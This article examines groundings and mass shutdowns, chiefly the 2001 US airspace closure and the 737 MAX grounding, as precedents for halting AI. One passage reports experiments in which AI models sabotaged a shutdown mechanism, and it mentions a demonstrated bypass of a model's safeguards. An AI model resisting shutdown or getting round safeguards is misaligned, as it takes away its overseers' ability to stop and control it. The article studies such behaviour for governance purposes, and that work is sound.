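# Fleet-wide groundings and mass technology shutdowns as precedents for halting AI

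## What it means to halt a technology

Halting a technology can mean taking a whole class of machines or products out of use at about the same time. Governments and companies have done this several times. On 11 September 2001, United States aviation officials ordered all civil aircraft over the country to land. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX airliner after two crashes. In the years after the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear reactors went offline until none was generating power. Manufacturers have also recalled a painkiller from stores and a smartphone from its owners.

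Fleet-wide groundings and mass technology shutdowns are possible precedents for halting artificial intelligence. Do any of them show that people could stop an AI system everywhere if they had to?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on the ways AI could bring about a civilisational catastrophe, accepts that operators can disconnect a model running on known machines. But the common view that off switches make precedents unnecessary also assumes, as the paper sets out, that someone notices the danger in time, that the dangerous activity sits in components people can reach, and that interrupting it does not create a worse hazard. Past halts provide evidence on all of these points, but the evidence is uneven because some halts began with a decision by people who had clear powers and others began with a faulty software update.

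### Five kinds of halt

An emergency order is an official command to stop immediately, given in response to a threat and often before anyone knows the threat's full extent. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, opens *The Law of Stop* (2026) with this case.

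In a grounding, a regulator forbids aircraft of a given type, or all aircraft, to fly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause. It did so through an emergency order, so groundings and emergency orders overlap. But when the design is suspect, as it was with the MAX, the halt naturally ends when someone corrects the design and shows that the correction works.

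A recall removes or repairs a product that customers already have, but does not necessarily halt its use. When Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 over Autosteer, a driver-assistance feature, it sent them a software update over the air. Perez notes that every affected car stayed on the road.

Some technologies may run only with an authority's permission, so the authority can halt them by suspending that permission or declining to renew it. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Japan's reactors went offline more gradually, as operators shut them down for scheduled inspections and could not get clearance to restart. When permission is withheld, the operator has to justify running, whereas under an emergency order the state usually has to justify stopping.

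Finally, some outages are unintentional. In early September 2026, a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's seawater desalination capacity. Such accidents are good evidence of what else stops when a technology stops and how long the technology takes to recover, but they are not evidence that anyone would be able or willing to order the same halt deliberately.

### The questions to ask of a halt

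Public discussion of stopping AI tends to run on the image of a red button or a "kill switch". Perez thinks the image misleads, because it makes stopping look like a single mechanical act when somebody must also have the right to press the button, a reason to press it and some plan for what happens afterwards. Perez breaks any arrangement for stopping a technology into four dimensions:

- *Technical affordances* are the forms of interruption that are physically possible: what people can stop, at which point, how fast, and with what collateral harm.
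- *Interruption authority* is the legal or institutional power to order the stop, including the procedure for contesting it.
- *Epistemic triggers* are the signals or evidence that suffice to justify a stop.
- *Epistemic standing* concerns whose knowledge counts in deciding that the trigger has occurred: anyone's, or only that of a certified expert, an official or the company itself.

The June 2026 withdrawal shows why it helps to distinguish these. Anthropic had the technical means to halt its models, since it could cut off access to them, but it disagreed with the government about the evidence and about who should have the final say on it. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm.

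For comparing halts as unlike as a grounding and a drug withdrawal, Perez's dimensions convert into three questions, and two more are worth adding:

1. What could people stop, and from where?
2. Who had the authority to stop it?
3. On what evidence did they act, and whose evidence was it?
4. What did the halt cost, and what did the technology's work in the meantime?
5. On what condition did the technology resume?

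Perez's scheme mainly covers collateral harm from the stop itself, but a long halt can also harm other people much later. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-well blowout of 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The harm from a halt depends largely on whether there is a substitute, meaning something that can do the halted technology's work in the meantime. An airline with other aircraft can wait out a grounding, but a town with only one source of water cannot wait out a shutdown of its supply.

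The conditions for restarting a technology get less attention than the stop, and Perez finds that current legal provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect them. In aviation, where these conditions are more developed, the FAA required specific corrections on each MAX before that aircraft flew again, without setting a date for the fleet's return or waiting for the accident investigations to finish. Anthropic's models also came back in stages, and worldwide access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026, after the company had trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass.

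### From the escalator to the AI agent

Alongside the four dimensions, Perez describes four types of stop, each with a familiar machine as its model.

The simplest example is stopping an escalator. The danger is visible, anyone may press the stop button, and pressing it is generally safe. Even so, the stop can fail because nobody presses the button. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a transit station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. That July the same escalator, with its stop mechanism unchanged, trapped a woman and was stopped within about two minutes.

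A process plant, such as a refinery, is harder to halt because an abrupt stop may itself cause the disaster. The plant holds material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, and trained operators have to shut it down in a set order. Fewer people therefore have the authority to order a stop. In California's refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but the qualified operator in charge gives the order. Even trained staff can misread the warning signs. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, control-room staff attributed alarms to a familiar minor fault, and a toxic release killed four workers.

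On a railway the difficulty is coordination, because a stopped train is a hazard to the train behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stalled train to go at least three-quarters of a mile back along the line to lay detonators, small charges that went off under the wheels of an approaching train to signal the driver to stop. Today, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver but does not apply the brakes, and the driver may carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely. This design is sensible, but it can still go wrong. In 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled London Underground carriage pulled the alarm. They saw little response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

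Perez's last type is the AI agent, a system that carries out tasks through software tools with little human supervision. The developer, the business that deploys the agent and the company that owns the computers can each stop only part of its activity. The effects of its earlier actions remain after it stops. Unlike an escalator or a train, the agent may also work against attempts to stop it.

The importance of that last feature is less settled than that of the others. Experimenters have induced some models to sabotage a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, but the dilemmas were staged. Perez also cites a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios in which resistance to shutdown was among the rarer forms of misbehaviour, at roughly 16%. The evidence for the division of control doesn't depend on such experiments, because that division follows from how companies build and sell these systems.

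None of the four types quite fits a fleet, and Perez treats groundings separately, among the stops that courts and agencies order. A fleet resembles a process plant in that each aircraft has to land before it can stop, so the FAA let MAX aircraft already in the air finish their flights. Once parked, though, an airliner stays where it is and doesn't endanger the others. The main task is to reach every unit, which depends on someone knowing where the units are and having power over whoever runs them.

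### What there is to stop in an AI system

The equivalent of a unit is less obvious in AI. Developers train a modern AI model by feeding a very large amount of data through a network of simple processing nodes and adjusting the strength of the connections between them until the results improve. These strengths, called weights, are stored as a file of numbers that is, for practical purposes, the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with less computing power and more human labour.

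Using a finished model, which engineers call inference or serving, is separate from training it. Each time someone asks a question, a computer runs the model's weights to produce an answer. A company can stop training new models and keep serving its existing ones for years.

A halt depends most on where a model's weights are held. Users of a hosted model send requests to servers the developer has chosen, and the developer can refuse to answer them. If the weights are open, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, and the developer has no control over the copies. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge that preventing the use of powerful weights becomes very challenging once they are public. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favours an international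 halt to frontier AI, but the point hardly depends on that position, because files are easy to copy and a recall would need the cooperation of everyone who had made a copy.

A model is also only part of what people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. An agent adds software that lets the model plan over many steps and operate tools such as a browser or a computer's files. Perez points out that a model that "sends an email" only produces a request, which an ordinary program with the account's password carries out. Somebody can therefore stop the agent by revoking the password or cutting the connection, whatever the model produces next.

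There are many places to intervene, and different organisations control them. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2026) describes options that range from blocking a single network address or disconnecting one chip to disconnecting an entire data centre. The organisation able to carry out an intervention may not be the one that developed the AI, and broader interventions are likely to interrupt more unrelated activity.

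### Three meanings of "halting AI"

People who speak of halting AI may have quite different acts in mind.

One kind of halt is withdrawing a single model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (closely related products built on the same underlying model). This resembles grounding one aircraft type. Other models keep working and can take over much of the load; Anthropic argued that other public models had comparable capability. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it quickly and on its own.

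Stopping all AI services would be more like closing the airspace. Every provider would have to stop serving every model, even the sound ones, and no other AI could fill the gap. No single developer could bring this about, so it would probably take action against computing power itself. Barnett and colleagues sketch a plan in which governments respond to an acute emergency and then monitor AI computing worldwide, either allowing some verified uses or switching the chips off completely. They hope consumer computers could stay exempt, but caution that this might fail if sufficiently advanced models had already spread.

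The remaining sense is stopping the development of stronger models. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company mainly wanted to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The model did not yet exist, so the delay took nothing away from users. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" for a milder idea, moderating when AIs above a chosen level of capability are developed.

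Writers do not always distinguish between these senses. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines a "Halt" as a global moratorium on both developing and deploying frontier systems (the most capable of their time), lasting until the field can justify confidence that it can proceed safely. It reserves "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let the world impose such a moratorium on demand, and a government could build this machinery without ever using it.

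Barnett and colleagues point out that if a dangerous model already exists, limits on training come too late to matter much and the effort has to go into restricting its use. Perez similarly complains that the AI companies' calls in 2026 to pace development leave open how anyone would stop a system already in operation. Past groundings, recalls and reactor shutdowns all dealt with things already in use, so they bear most directly on withdrawing a model or shutting down services, and only indirectly on whether governments could keep a stronger model from being built.

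## The closure of United States airspace on 11 September 2001

United States officials closed the country's airspace on 11 September 2001, after hijackers began using airliners as weapons and while nobody on the ground knew how many aircraft they had taken. According to the official count, clearing the airspace took about two and a half hours from the order to land. Officials improvised most of the operation.

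In 2001 the FAA directed traffic between airports from 22 regional centres. A Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, managed the flow of traffic nationwide. FAA headquarters in Washington had authority over all of them.

### The sequence by the clock

Hijackers flew one airliner into the World Trade Center's north tower at 8:46 a.m. and another into the south tower at 9:03. At about the time of the second crash, staff at the FAA's Boston Center determined from a recording that a hijacker had said he had "planes". They stopped departures from every airport in their area. The New York Center went further and at 9:05 declared "ATC zero", meaning that no aircraft could take off from, land in or cross its airspace. These times come from *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a staff statement from the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks. The aviation trade publication AIN (2007) puts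 the New York Center's spoken order at 9:06 and reports a written order at 9:08 telling aircraft already in its airspace to leave. Mike McCormick, who ran the New York Center, gave the order to clear the skies without consulting superiors, according to ABC News' *Watching Sept. 11 on a Flight Screen* (2002).

At 9:25 the Command Center extended the ban on departures to the whole country. AIN reported that the FAA's administrator, Jane Garvey, signed the written order at 9:29. The ban was a ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off. Taxiing aircraft turn back, but those already flying continue. FAA managers impose smaller ground stops almost every day, and the agency imposed another nationwide one in January 2023 after a computer failure.

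A third hijacked airliner struck the Pentagon at 9:38. Staff at the Command Center learned of it from television at 9:42, and their national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered all FAA facilities to tell every airborne aircraft to land at the nearest airport. Garvey later told Congress the order came at 9:45. An order to land is much harder for controllers to carry out than a ground stop. Every aircraft needs a new route, a long enough runway and somewhere to park, and controllers must keep them all apart on the way down.

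The formal closure came after most of the aircraft had landed. At 10:39 a.m. the FAA issued a notice to pilots closing operations at all civil airports. At 11:06 a.m. it issued Advisory 036, which suspended operations throughout the national airspace, according to *Shutting Down the Sky*, the archivist Megan Dwyre's account based on FAA records. Dwyre writes that the last commercial and private flights were down at 12:16 p.m. But according to AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001), the last airliner that had been over the continental United States when the order went out landed at 2:07 p.m. The two counts may have included different flights.

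The halt came too late to prevent any of that day's crashes. All four hijacked aircraft had taken off before the national ground stop, and the hijackers had seized the last one, United Airlines Flight 93, about 15 minutes before the order to land. Senator Ted Stevens said a week later that the decision had saved more lives than most people would ever know, which may be true but can't be confirmed from the timeline.

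At 9:42, officials saw a pattern but did not know its extent, and some of their information was wrong. Boston's staff suspected Delta Flight 1989 only because it was the same type of airliner as the first two hijacked planes and had left the same airport for a distant city. More than half an hour after American Airlines Flight 11 hit the north tower, someone at the FAA had told the military that it was still in the air and heading for Washington. Waiting for better evidence would have meant leaving thousands of aircraft in the air while controllers checked them one by one.

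### Landing about 4,500 aircraft

In the first fifteen minutes after the order to land, controllers rerouted more than 1,100 aircraft, according to Levin (2002) in *For air traffic controllers, a historic achievement*. On an ordinary day they rerouted about 20 an hour. Almost three-quarters of the aircraft had landed within an hour. Levin points out that the controllers were also lucky, because the weather was excellent across the country and most of the West Coast's first wave of flights had not yet left. By late afternoon, as many as 7,500 aircraft would have been aloft.

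The airlines handled much of the grounding. Their representatives sat in the Command Center beside FAA staff, and their dispatchers passed the order to cockpits by radio and text-message link. Continental Airlines alone ordered 100 diversions, though for most airliners the first suitable airport was their original destination, as AIN reported. Gates at the major airports filled within minutes, so later arrivals parked on the taxiways, which made it hard for anything else to move.

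Time's *The Day the FAA Stopped the World* reports that at 10:21 Garvey ordered incoming overseas flights to divert. Airlines called some aircraft back to Europe, but others were too far along to turn round. Canada closed its own airports to ordinary traffic while accepting diverted aircraft, as PBS NewsHour's *Airports Closed Across Nation* (2001) reported that day. Many landed at Gander in Newfoundland and at Halifax. Two Korean Air jets, low on fuel, landed at Whitehorse in the Yukon with Canadian fighters escorting them. AIN counted about 120 diversions to Canada shortly afterwards, while Levin gave 252 the following summer. The United States could refuse these aircraft only because Canada agreed to take them, along with any danger they carried.

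The number of aircraft in the air at the start is also uncertain. The Commission gives about 4,500. The FAA first estimated 4,300 and later settled on 4,546, while Garvey told Congress there had been 4,873, and CNN (2002) put the number above 6,000. Different definitions don't fully explain the disagreement, because Garvey counted only flights under instrument rules, which file a flight plan and follow controllers' directions. Her count left out light aircraft flying by sight, yet it exceeded the FAA's total for everything airborne. That morning the agency also admitted to the White House that it could not account for seven aircraft. Four were the planes that had crashed, but the FAA needed another hour and a half to find the other three, according to Time.

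Small private aircraft were the hardest to keep on the ground. The country had about 460 airports with control towers and more than 15,000 without, and officials acknowledged that they would struggle to prevent take-offs from airports without towers. On 12 September two F-16 fighters escorted a single-engined Cessna to the ground in West Virginia. Some private operators gave false call signs to get round the restrictions, so the Command Center repeated its warning that fighters would force unauthorised flights down. The airlines did not cause similar trouble, because there were few of them and they were in constant contact with the FAA.

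Some flying never stopped, or stopped only briefly, because the halt had exemptions from its first day. The Command Center released medical, military and police flights one at a time, and somebody had to check each one. The Center gave each flight a separate radar code, tied to details that included the route, the purpose of the flight and the name of everyone on board (AIN, 2007).

### Who gave the order

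Most early accounts credited Norman Mineta, the Secretary of Transportation, with the order to land all planes. The Washington Post reporters Bob Woodward and Dan Balz described Mineta shouting over the telephone to Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy administrator, to bring all the planes down. When Belger said that they were landing at the pilots' discretion, Mineta cursed pilot discretion and repeated the order. Government Executive's *Transportation Secretary occupies an unlikely space* (2002) also describes Mineta giving the order moments after the Pentagon caught fire, and calls the shutdown an example of the chain of command working as designed. Time credited Garvey with the ground stop and guessed that the White House had "almost certainly" approved it. The Mineta version still appears in KQED's obituary of him, *Norman Mineta, Who Broke Many Barriers for Asian Americans in Politics*.

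The journalist Joshua Green (2002), in *How Bob Woodward made Norman Mineta a false hero*, disputed this within months, drawing on FAA insiders and on Don Phillips, the Post's own transportation reporter. According to Phillips, local FAA officials acted first, and the Command Center and headquarters then agreed to extend the stop nationwide. Somebody called Mineta only after that, and he agreed. An FAA official filled a pause in the call by remarking that they could have let flights go on to their destinations. Mineta thought the FAA was still considering this and gave the famous order.

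In Green's account, Belger grounded flights fifteen minutes before Mineta heard of the attacks. That cannot be right if, as Government Executive reports, an aide told Mineta of the first crash at 8:55, because the grounding would then have come before the crash.

The Commission's staff had better evidence, including recordings of the FAA's telephone lines. They found that a manager at the Command Center asked headquarters shortly before 9:25 whether it wanted a nationwide ground stop. While executives at headquarters discussed this, the Command Center ordered one. The staff also attribute the 9:42 order to Sliney and do not mention any instructions from his superiors.

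Sliney and Belger testified in June at the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004). 11 September had been Sliney's first day in the job. He described the national ground stop as a natural extension of the regional ones already covering the East Coast. He said the order to land came from the supervisors and specialists around him, who were "searching for something more to do" when the Pentagon was hit. Belger, whom Green had credited with the decision, testified that the Command Center had the authority and made the right call, and that people at the Department of Transportation were coming to the same conclusion at the same time. So Mineta may well have given a real order, but one that controllers were already carrying out.

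It is less clear whether Sliney had the authority. Commissioner Slade Gorton suggested to him that, at least on one level, the two decisions were not his to make. Sliney replied that he believed they were, because his job was the safe and efficient operation of the national airspace. He relied on this general duty and cited no rule about clearing the airspace. Nobody tested his authority, because his superiors approved of what he had done. They might have judged his decisions differently if the threat had turned out to be a false alarm.

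On the same morning, staff did wait for permission before seeking military help. At 9:36 the Cleveland Center asked whether anyone had requested fighters to intercept United 93. The Command Center answered that people well above them had to make that decision. At 9:49 it suggested to headquarters that somebody should decide, and was told that everybody had just left the room. When the aircraft crashed at 10:03, no one at headquarters had asked the military for help. The Command Center itself was not always quick either. Boston had asked it to warn all pilots to secure their cockpits, and the Commission's staff found no evidence that its managers passed the warning on.

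So the halt succeeded largely because the people who could carry it out also felt entitled to order it. That position came partly from a dispute about delays. The FAA had given the Command Center more authority over traffic in March 2000 to relieve congestion, Government Executive reports. Garvey thought the centre's links to airline dispatchers across the country were critical on 11 September.

### The plan that nobody used by name

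In June 1971, the FAA and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian air defence organisation, issued a written plan for clearing the airspace. The plan, called Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids (SCATANA), replaced similar ones from earlier in the Cold War. In a defence emergency, controllers were to send all non-military aircraft to diversion airports. A priority list then determined who could fly, beginning with the President, the Canadian Prime Minister and the aircraft defending the continent.

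On 11 September officials followed much the same procedures without invoking the plan. AIN reported that they were probably unaware it existed, and that the FAA later retrieved it from its own archives to review it. Staff at the Command Center described their actions as ad hoc, which fits the Commission's view that the people involved were improvising. CNN's statement that no procedures existed is too strong, since the plan did exist.

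United States airspace had been closed to civil aircraft before 2001. Between 1960 and 1962, NORAD and the US Strategic Air Command held three exercises, called Sky Shield, in which bombers simulated a Soviet attack. To make room for them, the authorities grounded civil aircraft in Canada and all of the United States except Hawaii. The largest exercise began on 14 October 1961 and lasted twelve hours. Airlines had to cancel 2,900 flights, which affected 125,000 passengers. Airlines and airports had more than two months' notice, and many treated the day as a holiday. At what is now John F. Kennedy airport in New York, 40,000 people came to look round the new jets.

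Garvey told Congress that the 2001 grounding was the first in the country's history. After AIN's reporting, the FAA called it the first unplanned one, which is fairer and identifies the main difference from the exercises. Those had shown that the authorities could clear the sky on a schedule, with few aircraft in the air when the stop began, but they gave no practice in landing thousands of flights at once. AIN found no public record of a field test after 1962.

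The plan was nearly used by accident on 9 November 1979. Someone at NORAD mistook a computer simulation tape for a real attack, and FAA controllers in one region prepared to ground all civil aircraft. They discovered the error within six minutes and cancelled the order. Staff who know a plan well and can start it quickly can also start it by accident, and in this case checking early mattered more than acting quickly.

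### Reopening in stages

Planning for the restart began almost as soon as the aircraft were down. An Air Force officer quoted in *Command Cells Speed Airspace Reactivation*, an article in Aviation Week, recalled that his team started by asking how to get military, police and firefighting aircraft back up. Commercial flying took longer. An operations manager had stopped the system in minutes, but restarting it required agreement among the White House, the FAA, airline leaders and intelligence officials, who had quite different concerns. Mineta announced the return of commercial flights only after meeting with them through the day and night of 12 September.

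The main stages were as follows, according to the FAA's *Airports to Remain Closed, Mineta Says* (2001) and later press releases, and to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Airport closures in the United States following the events of 11 September* (2003).

| Date | What could fly |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Diverted flights, with their original passengers, and empty aircraft changing position |
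| 13 September, 11:00 a.m. | US airlines, from airports that had met the new security conditions |
| 14 September, 4:00 p.m. | Some private flights under instrument rules |
| 15 September | Foreign airlines |
| 22 September | Much of the flight training done by sight |

Each airport needed separate approval to reopen. Staff had to clear and search the terminal, end kerbside check-in and keep everyone without a ticket away from the gates. On the morning of 13 September the FAA listed fewer than 100 approved airports. By 9 a.m. the next day it had approved 421 of the 451 with scheduled airline service. The authorities could also withdraw permission. Crop-dusting aircraft resumed flying on 14 September, were grounded again two days later when the FAA heard of threats to use them to spread chemicals, and resumed on 18 September on condition that they kept away from the busiest airports.

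The restart condition was a list of measures that an airport could complete in about a day. It did not require proof that no hijackers remained, or a fix for the cockpit access that the hijackers had exploited. The Senate did not pass its bill for stronger cockpit doors until 11 October, four weeks after flights resumed. Officials could not have reopened the system so quickly without accepting some continuing risk.

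Reagan National, the airport closest to central Washington, stayed shut much longer. The National Security Council and the Secret Service opposed reopening it because it was close to the White House. Government Executive and two publications that the Canadian board consulted date the reopening to 4 October 2001, though an FAA spokesman told the board it was late October. The earlier date is more likely, since the spokesman was speaking two years later. Full operations were not due to resume until 15 April 2002, according to *Terrorism*, a brief news item (Cole, 2002). Several small airfields in Maryland were still closed in January 2002 because of a ban on private aircraft near the capital.

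### What the closure cost

The number of flights fell and recovered quickly. US airports handled 38,047 flights on 10 September, 252 commercial flights on 12 September and 34,743 flights on 18 September, according to the *9.11 Fact Sheet* from the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines. AIN reported a slower recovery at the time, with only 60% of commercial flights back after a week.

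Travellers had some alternatives to flying. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, cancelled its trains in the north-east on 11 September but had service running again by 6 p.m., with nearly twice its usual load. Greyhound's buses were mostly running the next day, and Southwest Airlines chartered buses. Trains and buses could not replace transcontinental flights for long, and an airline with its whole fleet grounded had no other aircraft to use. European carriers had the same problem during the volcanic ash closure of 2010.

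The closure itself accounts for only a small part of the airlines' losses in 2001. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *To Preserve the Continued Viability of the United States Air Transportation System* (2001), Congressman James Oberstar estimated that the industry incurred $300 million of expenses a day whether it flew or not. The closure lasted about two days, so by this measure it cost the airlines roughly $600 million. This overstates the cost because parked aircraft burn no fuel, but it also leaves out the slow restart, and Oberstar was arguing for federal aid when he gave his estimate. US passenger airlines lost $8.0 billion in 2001, by IATA's figures, so the $600 million estimate would have to be several times too low for the closure to explain most of that loss.

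Passenger numbers fell by 33% from August to September 2001, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. Two days without any flights would remove only about 7% of a month's traffic. Much of the remainder came after airspace reopened, when there were fewer flights, long security queues and many people who didn't want to fly. The reluctance to fly is clearest at Southwest, where September seat capacity fell by only 3.6% but passenger traffic fell by 21.6%, according to the airline figures that Lewis and Dunn reported.

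Fear of flying returned as the first anniversary approached, when 24.4% fewer people than expected were flying, according to a model by the economist David Clark cited in Marketplace's *Anxieties of flying have waned… for the most part* (2014). Clark's estimates may be too high, because his model also puts the fall in domestic travel in September 2001 at more than half, well above the Bureau's figure.

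Other costs came from the attacks themselves and would have arisen without the airspace closure. On 17 September aviation insurers gave airlines seven days' notice that they were cancelling cover for third-party damage from acts of war. Airlines could hardly fly without it, so this commercial decision might have grounded the industry again, but the US government provided cover of its own. US airlines continued to lose money through 2005, though by then the SARS outbreak and the Iraq war had added to their losses.

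Congress nonetheless treated the halt as something the government owed compensation for. The bill before Oberstar's committee offered airlines loans, loan guarantees and payment for direct losses caused by the government's own action. Press reports put the aid package at $15 billion, about 25 times the rough estimate of the two-day closure's cost, so most of it must have been meant for the aftermath. Some committee members objected that travel agents, hotels and airports had suffered too. Peter DeFazio wanted airline managers, shareholders and creditors to bear part of the burden, as they had in earlier rescues.

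The fear of flying may also have killed people. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal road crashes after the attacks with those in earlier years and argued that some Americans died because they drove instead of flying. This is plausible because driving long distances is much more dangerous than flying, but any count of the extra deaths depends on an estimate of how many people would have died on the roads anyway. The closure can explain few of these deaths, because it was over in two days, while the extra driving that Gigerenzer studied continued for months after flights resumed.

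## The worldwide grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes within five months killed 346 people. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and nearly four years in China, far longer than the airspace closure of 2001, because Boeing first had to correct a dangerous flaw in the aircraft's design.

The MAX was the fourth generation of Boeing's 737 and the company's best-selling jet. The FAA approved it in March 2017, and airlines began carrying passengers on it that May. By March 2019, 59 airlines had 387 MAX jets, 74 of them in the United States.

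### The fault

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handles close to a stall. A wing stalls when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep for it to produce enough lift. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a high angle of attack and the wing flaps were up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

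The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but the MCAS software relied on one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally. If the pilots pulled it up again, MCAS could repeat the push. On Lion Air Flight 610, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, with 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

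Boeing had counted on pilots to catch such a failure. At a meeting after the first crash, a Boeing official told American Airlines' pilots that the FAA had certified the software and a trained pilot together as one system. Hardly any of those pilots had known that MCAS existed. The FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the flight manual, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond in four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

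### Why the fleet kept flying after the first crash

The FAA first responded by instructing pilots. On 7 November 2018 it issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to operators about an unsafe condition. The directive told crews to treat unexpected nose-down movement as a "runaway stabiliser", an older type of failure with a standard checklist. FAA staff had named MCAS in a draft but deleted the name because they thought an unfamiliar term might confuse a crew in an emergency. Boeing described the system to airlines three days after the directive, after many of them had asked about it. On 27 November Boeing officials told American Airlines pilots that a software fix might take about six weeks.

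In December, FAA engineers estimated that without that fix the MAX fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, with over 2,900 deaths, even with the new instructions to pilots. They assumed that the fleet would reach 4,800 aircraft and that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS misfired. The MAX kept flying after a review board in the FAA's Seattle office saw the analysis on 11 December.

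The House committee translated the estimate into one fatal crash every two years, a rate that applies to a fleet more than twelve times as large as the one then in service. The decision looks less reckless when the estimate is applied to the aircraft then flying. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. If roughly 300 aircraft flew until then, the estimate implies about a 2% chance of another crash in that time, or a few per cent allowing for the fleet's gradual growth. Officials may have found that risk tolerable, though nobody has shown that they reasoned this way. The FAA declined to tell the committee who had known of the analysis, and Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, said he wasn't familiar with the details.

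The assumption about pilots was probably the larger mistake. The FAA had little data on how crews respond to unusual failures, and Boeing held the only directly relevant simulator result. A crash in the MAX's eighteenth month of service was already some reason to doubt that 99 crews in 100 would cope.

Steve Dickson, who became the FAA's administrator in August 2019, later gave conflicting accounts of how much the agency had known. He testified that it had not known the root cause when it made the estimate. In written answers, he said it had known that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS and had already decided that the design must change. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, were scathing about the FAA, but this contradiction is in Dickson's own answers. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General later concluded that the FAA had not fully understood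 Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. The agency therefore seems to have learned what was wrong during the months when it let the aircraft keep flying.

Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs. In February 2019, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off". Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed less than a month later.

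### From one regulator to the next

China's regulator moved first, ordering Chinese airlines on 11 March to stop flying the MAX by 6 p.m. local time, about 28 hours after the crash. They had 96 of the jets, according to RNZ's *China orders airlines to stop using Boeing 737 Max aircraft* (2019), or about a quarter of the world's fleet. The regulator said that both aircraft had been newly delivered and had crashed soon after take-off, which gave the accidents "some degree of similarity", as DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019) reported.

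The Chinese regulator had also been dissatisfied since the first crash. Its deputy director, Li Jian, said the FAA and Boeing had not adequately answered its questions about the software. In the Los Angeles Times' *Across the globe, a question of air safety* (2019), Li said of the Americans, "They have had difficulty making a decision, so we took the lead."

The FAA took the opposite view the same day. It told other regulators in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) that people were drawing similarities between the crashes but that it had no data to act on. The notice persuaded few of them. Singapore and Australia barred the MAX the next day (Park and Whitley, *Boeing Crisis Escalates as 737 MAX Is Barred From Australia and Singapore*, 2019), and Britain, France, Germany and others followed.

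The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) announced two directives suspending flights from 19:00 UTC on 12 March, one for operations in Europe and one for foreign airlines flying into, within or out of the European Union. In the second, *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), EASA wrote that it could not exclude "that similar causes may have contributed to both events".

About three hours after the European order took effect, Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting administrator, said that the agency's review showed "no systemic performance issues" and that no foreign regulator had supplied data that would justify a grounding. He was probably right about the data, but foreign regulators were applying a different test. EASA was willing to ground the aircraft because it could not rule out a common cause, while the FAA wanted evidence of one before acting.

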